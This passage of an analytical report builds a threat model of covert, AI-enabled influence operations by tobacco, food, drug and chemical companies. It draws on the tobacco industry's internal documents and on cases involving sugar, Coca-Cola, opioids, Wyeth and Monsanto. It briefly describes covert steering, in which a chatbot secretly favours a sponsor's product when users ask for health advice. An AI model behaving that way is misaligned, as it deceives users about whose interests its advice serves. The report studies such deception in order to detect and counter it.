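# AI-Enabled Influence Operations by Companies That Sell Health-Related Products: Building and Judging a Threat Model

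## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that sell tobacco, food, medicines and other products that affect health have long tried to shape the rules, research and advice their sales depend on. Much of that work is open lobbying and advertising, and some of it is covert. Suppose a health ministry proposes to ban flavoured nicotine products and receives 12,000 public comments in six weeks, most of them opposed. The comments appear to come from people such as a shopkeeper who fears for his trade, a nurse, and a former smoker who credits mint pouches with helping her quit. No two read alike, and the ministry does not know that a manufacturer wrote 9,000 of them with generative AI and submitted them as the views of ordinary people. This example is imaginary, but Dutch News reported a related episode in a European Union consultation in *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition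 to EU rules* (2026). This report asks whether companies whose profits depend on health rules, health science or health advice would use generative AI in this way, and whether the people who plan against AI misuse give these companies too little weight.

The damage in the example is less obvious than it looks, because comments are not votes. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes how commenting works in the United States. Agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and consider whatever is relevant in them, and courts expect an answer to any comment that raises a significant issue. Agencies do not have to follow the majority. But the nurse's comment looks like evidence about patients and the shopkeeper's looks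 like evidence about trade, and both are fabricated. ACUS notes that comments under false names lose value as information, especially when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Volume also does harm. In a statement attached to the recommendation, Randolph May, a senior fellow of the conference, recalled about 22 million form comments in one telecommunications rulemaking, which often overwhelmed the agency.

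### Large language models and threat models

The text-generating program in the example is a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in the text. Further training makes it follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT add a chat window, web access and filters to a language model. "Generative AI" is a broader term that also covers programs that make images, audio and video.

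For a ministry, the important property of AI-written letters is their variety. Older letter-writing campaigns sent the same text thousands of times, and some US agencies use de-duplication software to find and group the copies. A language model can word every letter differently at almost no cost, so searching for copies catches much less. Uplift is what AI adds to an actor's ability beyond what the actor could already do without it. A company that can afford to hire fifty copywriters may gain less uplift than a lone activist, but it also gains secrecy because fewer people need to know about the campaign, which is no help to someone who already works alone.

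A threat model is a written account of who might cause a harm, why, by what steps, what traces they would leave, and how likely and how bad the harm would be. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for finding the weak points of an AI system and anticipating how someone could exploit them. The broader sense suits this subject better, since the weak point may be a consultation website or a journal's disclosure form. In either sense, a threat model helps people direct limited effort. An AI company needs to know which patterns of use to watch for, a regulator needs to know whether to verify commenters' identities, and a journal editor needs to know which authors to question. Listing the traces lets others check the model. If a type of campaign should leave certain traces and people who look hard never find them, the estimate of its likelihood should fall.

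Traces also matter for attribution, which means showing who produced, directed or paid for a campaign. Company campaigns are often hard to attribute because much of the work goes through an intermediary, meaning a public relations, lobbying, data or software firm that runs the campaign for a client.

### Names for the methods

Fake comments are one of several methods the nicotine manufacturer could use. It could also fund an "Adult Flavour Network" with a website and a spokeswoman, and not disclose the funding. That would be a front group, an organisation that appears independent but that an interested company funds or directs. The manufacturer could pay people, or run software, to post online as angry customers. That would be astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. A mass comment campaign is the organised submission of many comments to a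 public body that is consulting on a rule. It may or may not be astroturfing, depending on how the organiser presents it.

Other methods target science. Manufactured doubt means paying for research, reviews or commentary meant to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. *The science of spin*, a public health article on the tactic, stresses that the spun version stays close to the truth, which makes it hard for an outsider to recognise. The manufacturer might fund six small studies of flavours and teenagers, each too short to detect an effect, then cite all six as proof that experts disagree. In ghostwriting, a related practice, a company writes a text that appears under the name of an apparently independent author, such as a professor who signs a review after light edits. AI has also created covert steering, a method with no close precedent, in which a chatbot favours a sponsor's product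 or position without telling the user. For example, someone who asks how to stop smoking might hear about one firm's pouches first.

The evidence for the older methods is strong. Tobacco companies used them for decades and left a record in industry documents, which are internal papers made public through lawsuits, settlements or leaks.

### Which companies count

In this report, a commercial actor is a company, a trade association, or a paid agent of either, whose income depends on how a product is regulated, studied or regarded. The definition covers makers of products that harm health, such as tobacco, nicotine, alcohol, and some foods and chemicals. It also covers makers of drugs, supplements and medical devices meant to improve health, and clinics that sell treatments. The World Health Organization's *Commercial determinants of health* (2024) similarly uses that phrase for private-sector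 activity that affects health for better or worse, and lists research funding and lobbying among the ways it does so.

Much of the concern comes from the number of deaths linked to the first group's products. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026) attributes 7.2 million deaths a year worldwide to tobacco, 2.3 million to ultraprocessed foods, 1.8 million to alcohol and 1.8 million to manufactured chemicals and pesticides. It also counts 8.1 million for fossil fuels, which are outside this report's scope because few people buy or regulate fuel as a health product. These are deaths from the products themselves. Any influence campaign accounts for an unknown and much smaller share, roughly the deaths that a rule would have prevented during the time the campaign delayed it.

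Vaccine makers and cigarette makers are on the same list because a product's worth does not determine how its maker behaves. The same article names vaccine development as commercial activity that benefits health, and Wilcock, Hopkin and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Determinants of Health*, insist that public health is not opposed to commerce. But *The science of spin* lists drug companies that obscured how addictive opioids are beside the makers of asbestos, even though opioids relieve pain. The two groups of companies tend to want different things: a cigarette company mostly gains from delay and doubt, whereas a drug or device company needs approval, insurance coverage and doctors' recommendations, so it is tempted to overstate certainty. Some products belong to both groups. *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, a Tobacco Tactics reference page built on academic research into the industry, describes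 cigarette companies that sell newer nicotine products as "reduced risk" and use them to claim a public health role.

### Three tests for telling advocacy from an influence operation

Companies have every right to argue their case, so a threat model that treats all corporate persuasion as a threat is useless. The literature has no settled way to separate influence operations from legitimate persuasion. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) acknowledges that there is little consensus and defines the operations by who performs them, namely "threat actors" who set out to sway opinion and manipulate decisions. This definition suits a hostile intelligence service but fits a listed company poorly, because an analyst would have to decide that the company is a threat before examining what it did.

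*What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any organised attempt to affect an audience, including a fast-food billboard, so the task is to judge which ones a democracy can accept. The criteria are the transparency of a campaign's origins, the quality of its content and what it urges people to do. A campaign must be acceptable on all three, so true information from a concealed source fails, as does false information from an open one.

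This report adapts that scheme into three tests, which are whether the company discloses that it is the sponsor, whether the speaker is who they appear to be, and whether the claims are true. An organised effort to change beliefs or decisions is an influence operation if it fails any one test by hiding or misstating who is behind it, who is speaking or what is true. The tests leave out Yadav and colleagues' concern with calls to violence, since health campaigns usually ask people to write to a ministry or keep buying something. They split the transparency criterion into separate tests for sponsor and speaker because a real person can speak for a hidden sponsor, and a company that discloses its sponsorship can still quote a customer who does not exist.

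Four invented cases show how the tests work.

A manufacturer sends the ministry a signed, forty-page submission on its own letterhead. It argues that a ban will push buyers towards smugglers, and notes that it paid for the main study it cites. The sponsor and the speaker are both clear. If the claims hold up, this is advocacy, even if a language model drafted every page. If the company leaves out a second study of its own that found the opposite, the submission fails on truth, even though its source is disclosed.

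Suppose a manufacturer emails its customers a form letter that names the company as organiser, and 6,000 of them read it, agree and send it to the ministry. This passes if the letter is accurate. ACUS says that wide participation, including mass comments, is no problem in itself. The same campaign becomes astroturfing if the company removes its name so that the 6,000 letters look independent. A harder case is a tool that asks the customer a few questions and then writes a personal letter in the first person. The customer is real and pressed "send", which was essentially Philip Morris International's defence of its own tool, as Eunews (2026) reported it. ACUS's categories date from 2021, before such tools were common, and under them the letter would be computer-generated but not falsely attributed. The speaker test therefore also has to compare the letter with what the customer said. If the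 letter says "vaping saved my marriage" and the customer said nothing like that, the words have no real speaker.

An asthma charity with real patients on its board writes to a regulator, urging it to approve a new inhaler quickly. The inhaler's maker is the charity's largest donor, but neither the charity's website nor its letter discloses this. Every patient is genuine and every claim may be correct, yet the letter fails on sponsorship because the donation is undisclosed. Taking the money is not the fault, and many patient groups take company money. A sentence of disclosure would fix the problem, provided the patients, not the company, wrote the letter.

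A company might invent a citizen, such as "Maria, a nurse from Leeds", who tells the ministry what she has seen on her ward. The comment misleads the ministry about who is speaking and who is behind it. It is also untrue, because nobody saw those things, even if each of its general statements about nicotine is accurate. If the company had used a real nurse's name, ACUS would class the comment as falsely attributed. False attribution harms the person named and may be a crime.

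The tests deliberately leave out the use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied how people used AI to shape public opinion in India and Taiwan. It found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. Health companies might behave differently from political creators, but the finding is enough to show that AI-made content is not necessarily deceptive.

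Truth is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because health evidence is often incomplete and a company may sincerely hold a minority reading of it. Yadav and colleagues look for content that is demonstrably and repeatedly false, or misleading, which is a sensible threshold. It helps to check sponsor and speaker first, because payment records and identities can settle those questions without judging the science.

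### What "underweighted" claims

Planners underweight commercial actors if they give them less attention than the actors' expected harm warrants. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and multiplying the two gives expected harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a planning team thinks a foreign state has a 10 per cent chance this year of running a campaign that would cause 1,000 deaths, and a company has a 40 per cent chance of running one that would cause 500. The expected harm is 100 deaths from the state and 200 from the company. If the team spends nine of every ten hours on the state, it underweights the company, even though the state's campaign would kill more people.

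The claim therefore needs evidence about both attention and harm, and attention is easier to observe. In their chapter on influence and manipulation, Bengio and colleagues give criminals seeking money and political actors spreading extremism as examples of malicious users. They discuss companies mainly as sellers that place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or deploy AI sales agents. Among health researchers, Maani, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *The Politics and Profit of Disinformation in Public Health* that most work has dealt with misinformation, meaning false information in general, and less with disinformation, which people spread knowingly for money, power or reputation.

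Giving these operations little attention is reasonable if they do little harm. Bengio and colleagues also report limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory, and that distributing content often costs more than producing it. This weakens the case for more attention, though perhaps less for companies than for others, because a firm with shops, customer lists and an advertising budget has already paid for much of its distribution. Courts, advertising regulators and journalists can also watch companies in ways they cannot watch a foreign intelligence service, and an estimate of expected harm has to account for what they already prevent.

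### The order of the work

Anyone who writes or reviews a threat model of this kind has to start with the historical record, first the tobacco industry's internal documents and then the evidence on whether other industries behaved the same way. The next step is to check what companies have already done with generative AI. The writer can then estimate uplift, meaning how far AI can persuade the public and, separately, what it adds to manufactured science and to the advice that chatbots give. Motive comes next, because ability matters little if a company judges the legal and reputational risk too high. The writer can then write the models and weigh them against the threat from states. The traces named in the models guide detection and attribution. Countermeasures come after that, because a defence against fake citizens will do nothing about a patient group with an undisclosed donor.

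## Reading the tobacco industry's internal documents as evidence

Lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette makers to publish millions of internal documents, so outsiders can read how these companies privately planned to influence public opinion, which is seldom possible with other companies. The documents are the best source on how a company builds an influence operation and what one costs. They are easy to misread because the files mix orders and invoices with sales pitches, rejected ideas and press cuttings.

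### How the papers became public

An anonymous whistleblower leaked the first batch in 1994, after copying a few thousand confidential pages from the Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation. One set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to have it removed and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the archive that grew out of that gift. In July 1995 the medical journal *JAMA* ran a series of papers on the leak, opening with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

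The lawsuits produced far more documents. In 1994 the attorneys general of Mississippi and Minnesota sued the industry to recover what smoking-related illness had cost their states, and Florida, Texas and the other states later took similar action. Minnesota's 1998 settlement made the companies put their trial documents in two public depositories, one in Minneapolis and one, for British American Tobacco, in Guildford, England. Later that year 46 attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the American companies to post the documents on websites. The companies supplied an initial 40 million pages. UCSF opened its archive in 2002.

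The library now holds more than 26 million documents covering several industries, according to *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* by the library's director, Tasker. The UCSF Library puts the tobacco papers at 15 million. Another large set, from the e-cigarette company Juul Labs, had reached 4.9 million files by early 2026, according to Glantz in *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*.

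Even so, the documents are incomplete. According to the Justice Department, a court found in 2004 that eleven Philip Morris executives had broken its order to preserve documents, and fined the company $2.75 million. The library's search page also has a filter for restricted documents, which the public cannot open. A campaign may therefore have happened even if a search finds no trace of it.

### Searching and citing

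The full text is searchable online, and the useful search terms are the industry's own. Second-hand smoke usually appears in the files as ETS, for "environmental tobacco smoke". Many projects had code names, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015) explains some of them. For instance, Project AA was a secret R. J. Reynolds effort from 1982 to 1984 to win more young women as customers.

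Scanning errors can hide papers from exact searches. In the scanned title of one 1993 plan, "launching" has become "LAUNCIIING". According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, typing a tilde after a word finds similar spellings, and a number after the tilde sets how many letters may differ. A search for launching~1 would miss the garbled title, while launching~2 should find it. An exact search would still find this plan because the word appears correctly further down, but a shorter paper might contain the word only once.

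Most litigation papers carry a Bates number, a serial number stamped on the page. Looking up the next number can turn up an attachment or a reply. The library flags two files as possible duplicates only if they match in collection, title, date, page count and availability, so copies from two companies' files count separately. This inflates search totals, but a copy in a rival's files also suggests that the companies shared the paper.

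A citation to a document in the UCSF Industry Documents Library needs the author, title, date, collection and the document's address in the library. One of the library's own examples is S. Boyse, "Far East ETS Programme", 26 July 1991, British American Tobacco. The collection here is British American Tobacco, the company whose files held the paper, though a company may not have written every paper in its files. Some documents came from outside the industry. For example, the library holds a copy of a hostile magazine article about Philip Morris's front groups, with a Bates number.

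### The main campaigns

By 1950 medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met with John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because by funding research they could amplify the scientists who doubted the link.

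On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as their responsibility, said they believed their products were harmless, and promised to pay for research. They signed the advertisement, so it passes the tests for sponsor and speaker. It fails the test for truth because it presented the research programme as a search for answers, when Hill had recommended the programme as a way to keep the question of harm open.

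Six manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee that year to hand out the money, and in 1964 renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research, dropping "industry" from the name, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The committee hired Robert Hockett as its associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses the leaked Brown & Williamson papers to examine how industry lawyers helped choose which outside projects the companies funded.

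The best-known sentence in the archive, "Doubt is our product", dates from 1969. It comes from a set of Brown & Williamson papers that SourceWatch, a wiki about public relations, catalogues in its entry *Smoking and Health Proposal* as a nine-page speech or presentation. The writer added that doubt was also "the means of establishing a controversy". Three years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote a memo to its president describing the past two decades as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* calls the memo a Lorillard document, although Panzer worked for the institute. Panzer was describing what the industry had already done, so his memo is better evidence of conduct than the 1969 proposal.

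The companies later needed a different argument in court. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor says in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) that they defended themselves against smokers' lawsuits by claiming that everyone had always known smoking was harmful.

The European Environment Agency finds that from the 1970s the tobacco industry influenced how researchers collected, interpreted and published data on second-hand smoke, much as it had done for smoking in the 1950s. Evidence of harm to bystanders seriously threatened the industry because it gave governments a reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants. Under Philip Morris's 1988 proposal for a "Whitecoat Project", scientists and contract laboratories would produce research and the company's law firm would act as a "legal buffer", according to Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco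 Helped Create "the Junkman"*, the hostile article in the archive.

By 1993 Philip Morris had two public bodies working on the issue. One was the National Smokers Alliance, which claimed to be an independent organisation of individual smokers. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created it for Philip Morris and spent millions of dollars of tobacco money on newspaper advertisements, paid canvassers, telemarketers and a free telephone line. The Alliance's stated mission to "empower" smokers worried the strategists, because most smokers wanted to quit. One wrote, "We don't want to 'empower' them to the point that they'll quit."

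The other body was The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, or TASSC. It covered science in general so that complaints about second-hand smoke research would appear alongside complaints about asbestos rules, radon limits and pesticide scares. Press coverage had already tied Burson-Marsteller to the smokers' group, so Philip Morris gave TASSC to another firm, APCO Associates. *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (UCSF, 2001) reports that Philip Morris hoped the coalition would pass for an independent body.

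### The 2006 judgment

A federal court has tested much of this record. The Justice Department sued the leading cigarette makers in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* on 17 August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages.

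Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken racketeering laws, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the risks of smoking. She relied on the internal papers, and SourceWatch reproduces the paragraph where she quoted Panzer's memo. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, she also disbanded several industry associations and made the companies keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years.

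The financial penalty was small. An appeals court had already ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion in past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result largely a moral victory. In 2009 an appeals court upheld part of the ruling and set part aside, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the US Surgeon General. The corrective advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

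In a threat model, the judgment should carry more weight than any single memo, because the companies' lawyers had the chance to dispute the documents and question the witnesses. But it was a civil case, so the government only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The finding also applies only to the companies the judge held liable, so it is not proof about a nicotine start-up founded in 2019 or a food company.

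### Grading the evidence

Most documents in the archive never came before a judge, so the reader has to decide how closely each one is connected to something that happened.

An internal order shows what a person with authority wanted done, but it doesn't prove that people followed it. While TASSC was preparing its launch, Jack Lenzi, a Philip Morris public affairs director, explained why John Boltz, who managed the company's media affairs, would not telephone reporters: "We thought it best to remove any possible link to PM". Lenzi was also drafting answers to journalists' questions about the coalition, in which the company would neither deny being a sponsor nor give dollar figures. In this case there is a second source. When a Denver radio station asked who was paying for the group, TASSC's spokesman, the former New Mexico governor Garrey Carruthers, answered by saying who it was not defending.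 Together, these sources still don't show that the scientists who joined TASSC knew where the money came from.

A payment record is stronger evidence, but it has to show that money was paid. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes a Philip Morris memo containing a request for $6,000 to pay J. J. Boddewyn, an academic, to write a report rebutting claims that Marlboro's marketing aimed at children. Citing this as proof that Philip Morris paid Boddewyn $6,000 would be a mistake, because the memo records only the request. A ledger entry or a cashed cheque would show the payment. Boddewyn disclosed in a 1989 journal article that he had been a paid expert witness for the industry, which confirms a financial tie but not that particular fee. Even a proven payment would not show whether the money changed his opinion or rewarded one he already held.

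Plans are the most common documents and the easiest to overrate. In autumn 1967, tobacco chief executives approved Project A, a Tobacco Institute plan to air three television spots on smoking and health and survey the public before and after. The networks apparently refused the spots in 1970. A researcher who found only the approval might wrongly conclude that the spots aired. The plan is still good evidence of motive, since the executives were willing to go ahead.

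A plan that reads like an order may be only a proposal. In an undated memo to Philip Morris, apparently from early 1993, Humber, of Burson-Marsteller, set out how to fight the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its report on second-hand smoke. One heading is "Sue the Bastards!", but Humber conceded that the company had already rejected that idea more than once, and he closed by calling the memo an outline for discussion. He was also selling his services, and asked in the memo to discuss his qualifications for the work. A trade report in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) notes that the industry had held back many of its public relations advisers' ideas, and describes lawyers as the "final censor".

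The weakest grade of evidence is inference from timing, where a company campaigns for something and then gets it. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* describes how the tobacco industry formed a lobbying group against tighter EPA limits on phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. The group lobbied Congress and hired a former EPA scientist to publish an article that played down the risks. The EPA then dropped the new standard. The campaign may well have helped, but grain stores use phosphine too, so other businesses probably objected. A researcher would need the EPA's own records to learn why officials changed their minds, because the industry's files cannot show this.

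### One campaign as a list of tasks

Tobacco Tactics sorts the industry's methods into broad strategies, such as managing information and managing coalitions. These categories are useful for describing a campaign but too general for estimating its cost. Dividing the work into six tasks helps with that: setting up an organization, recruiting experts, writing texts, finding people who appear to be ordinary citizens, placing material and watching opponents.

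TASSC is the best campaign to cost this way because its launch plan survives. APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993), dated 15 October, gives three budget options. The largest would send Carruthers to eight cities for about $91,000, and the others would cover six cities for $74,700 or three for about $59,100. Rampton and Stauber add figures from other internal memos. There is little evidence on finding citizens, so that row of the table draws on two campaigns that Burson-Marsteller ran.

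| Task | People | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a body | APCO staff, answering to Philip Morris managers | $37,500 a month plus expenses; $880,000 budgeted for 1994 | About 15 months from first proposal to launch |
| Recruit experts | APCO staff to find and coach scientists; Carruthers as spokesman | $5,000 a month for Carruthers; coaching within APCO's fee | One day's training for Carruthers; calls and meetings for the others |
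| Write texts | APCO writers, producing fact sheets, speeches and opinion articles for members to use | Within a launch fee of $39,500 to about $56,000 that also covered other tasks | Just over three weeks from the plan to the start of the tour |
| Find apparent citizens | APCO, through kits for members; elsewhere, Burson-Marsteller with canvassers and telemarketers | 250 press and member kits, not priced separately; millions of dollars for the National Smokers Alliance | 349 letters from one drive that began in September 1992 |
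| Place material | Carruthers, local members and APCO staff, using Boltz's list of friendly reporters | Expenses of $19,600 for three cities or $35,100 for eight, including some printing | Two weeks for the whole tour; one or two days a city |
| Watch opponents | APCO staff, reading trade papers and campaigners' newsletters | Within APCO's fee | Continuous, with a monthly report |

This evidence varies in strength. The fees, expenses and timetable come from the plan, and no payment record confirms which option Philip Morris bought. The 15 months are counted from a proposal that SourceWatch's *TASSC (Doc. Index)* dates to 23 September 1992, a date worth checking against the original. The plan set the media tour for two weeks in November 1993, but the tour began in December, with stops that included San Diego, Dallas and Denver. The count of 349 letters comes from Humber, who had an interest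 in a good result. The letters were meant for a petition to President George H. W. Bush about regulation in general, so the signers may have been sincere.

The monthly retainer and the launch fee may cover the same work, so adding them together could count some costs twice. APCO noted that the plan left out Boltz's fees because he had a separate contract. The plan also left out the cost of briefings for foreign reporters, which Philip Morris's European and Latin American divisions would pay for.

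The retainer came to $450,000 a year and Carruthers to $60,000. If both came out of the 1994 budget of $880,000 (close to $2 million today), people's time took up more than half of it before anyone paid for travel, printing or advertising. Other experts could cost more than Carruthers. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* reports that in 1992 the Tobacco Institute planned to pay one lawyer $100,000 for seminars and writing and another $100,000 for media tours and briefings, as part of a campaign to have the law treat smokers as disabled.

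Finding credible names was also slow. In March 1993, before the launch, Tom Hockaday of APCO wrote a memo on people who might sign opinion articles. One of them replied that his organisation would not put its name to articles that others had written. SourceWatch's *Dioxin, DDT and "other scares"* infers that APCO already had the texts and was looking for signatures. The refusal is consistent with that, but also with an offer to draft something later.

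All this work meant that many people knew. The surviving papers name about a dozen people at Philip Morris and APCO who had some part in TASSC, besides the reporters, members and suppliers who dealt with them. One of the dozen, APCO vice president Neal Cohen, boasted at a lobbyists' conference in February 1994 about how his company set up front groups, and the *New York Times* used his remarks in an article in March 1996. Philip Morris soon moved TASSC to another firm. The memos about hiding Philip Morris's role became public only through the lawsuits.

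## Testing whether the pattern holds beyond tobacco

The tobacco papers describe a few companies in one industry, mostly between the 1950s and the 1990s. A threat model for a food company or a drug maker needs some reason to think that company would behave similarly. Public health researchers often say that other industries share a "playbook" with tobacco. One way to check this claim is to look at cases that differ from tobacco in the product, the decade and how the conduct came to light.

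The five cases here involve sugar, soft drinks, opioid painkillers, hormone therapy for hot flushes and a weedkiller, so some of the companies make useful products.

### Five cases

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade body, paid Harvard nutrition scientists $6,500 (about $49,000 in 2016 money) to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes and did not disclose the foundation's funding. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016) reconstructs the arrangement from internal documents found by Cristin Kearns, a dentist and researcher.

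Historians disagree about whether the sugar industry's money changed anything. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer think it did not. *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a release from Oppenheimer's school of public health at CUNY, sets out their case. The Harvard team had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry disliked the result, but the sugar industry heard about it and paid the team to elaborate on what they already believed. Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the reviewers judged the evidence against sugar by a double standard, and that their earlier beliefs did not excuse this.

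Both accounts could be right. A company that picks scientists who already agree with it only has to pay for their opinion to reach more readers, which is cheap and hard to detect. The review still fails the test for sponsorship, but journals did not require disclosure in 1967, so the missing disclosure is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide the money.

Coca-Cola's intent is clearer. The company spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who presented obesity as an imbalance between calories eaten and calories burned, which made exercise look like an alternative to drinking less cola. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community*, analysed the proposal for the network, which Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, Rhona Appelbaum, emailed to a few academics in July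 2014. The proposal describes a "growing war" between public health and private industry and calls for an "honest broker" in it. Four months earlier, Appelbaum had told two of the academics, Steven Blair and James Hill, that the company needed to be "hands-off" as the network started.

The *New York Times* revealed the funding in August 2015. The network closed before the end of that year, and the University of Colorado returned a $1 million grant. US Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained the emails in 2016 through a state freedom of information request. The proposal also mentions nominating the network's scholars to government panels and running workshops for journalists, but it does not show that either happened. The network cost Coca-Cola less than its grants to Blair for work on energy balance. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, a study of the company's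 research funding, puts those grants at around $5.4 million.

Opioid makers gave money to groups that already had a cause. *Fueling an Epidemic*, a 2018 report by the staff of US Senator Claire McCaskill, found that five manufacturers had given nearly $9 million to 14 pain groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. Some of these groups opposed federal advice to prescribe fewer opioids. American charities do not have to name their donors publicly, so readers of a group's leaflet often could not tell who had paid for it. The totals became public because McCaskill asked the companies for them. An earlier Senate Finance Committee inquiry had a quicker effect. The American Pain Foundation closed in May 2012, just as the committee began asking about its drug-company money.

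The patients in these groups were real, and many were in severe pain, so the problem with the groups' campaigns was their sponsorship, not who was speaking. The manufacturers' own marketing went further. According to *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*, manufacturers recruited youth coaches and school nurses to encourage opioid use by children, and ran unbranded campaigns that urged adolescents to ask clinicians for pain medicine.

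Between 1997 and 2003 the drug company Wyeth used a medical writing firm, DesignWrite, to produce more than 50 journal articles about its hormone therapy drugs for menopause. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes how the articles were written. DesignWrite wrote a first draft, Wyeth commented on it, and only then did the firm send the approved second draft to the academic whose name would appear on the paper. One academic asked whether this made her more of an "editor" than a writer. Some signed off and others insisted on contributing, and the documents contain no evidence that Wyeth paid them for it. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four papers on clinical trials. In 1997 Wyeth also assigned it 20 review articles at $20,000 each, so the 24 papers would have cost $500,000.

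The articles played down the risk of breast cancer and promoted unapproved uses such as preventing dementia. In 2002 a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, showed that the therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. More than 14,000 people then brought claims against Wyeth over breast cancer, and the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. In *Ghostwriting* (2009) the journal's editors called for strong action against the practice. Fugh-Berman discloses that she was a paid expert witness in the litigation, but much of her account consists of the firm's own emails and invoices, which readers can check.

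Monsanto's case took the longest to reach an outcome. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found no significant health risk to humans from glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In February 2015 a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on another review by having the company write sections, while the outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". According to California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe*, the employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 paper the same way. The email became public in 2017 through lawsuits over Roundup. The email is one person's recollection 15 years later, and a draft with Monsanto's edits would be better evidence.

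The paper stood for eight years, and Health New Zealand still relied on it in 2024 guidance about pesticide drift. The researchers who asked for a retraction in July 2025 say they were the first to do so (Science Media Centre, *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*). The journal retracted the paper that November. In extracts published by the nutrition scholar Nestle (2026), the journal's editor wrote that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it, but he gave no sum.

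Sixty-six scientists, including current and former employees of Dow and of the consulting firms Exponent and Ramboll, want the retraction reversed. In the editorial *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out that the editor identified no scientific error, and argue that later reviews with fuller data reached the same conclusion. Two of the reviews they cite are not very independent. Helmut Greim, who led one, also signed the editorial. Williams led the other, which appeared in a journal that has attached expressions of concern to articles he co-wrote for not fully disclosing Monsanto's involvement.

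The regulators' responses are harder to dismiss. Borgert and colleagues report that the European Food Safety Authority found that ghostwriting of the 2000 review would not have changed its assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its new assessment would not use the paper (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). So the ghostwriting may have had little effect on these regulators, and the paper's conclusion may even be correct, but neither would establish who wrote it.

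### The same tasks in five industries

The six tasks in the tobacco campaign for "sound science" also work for comparing these cases. "No record" means that the sources for the case do not mention the task. Companies may have done more than their opened files show.

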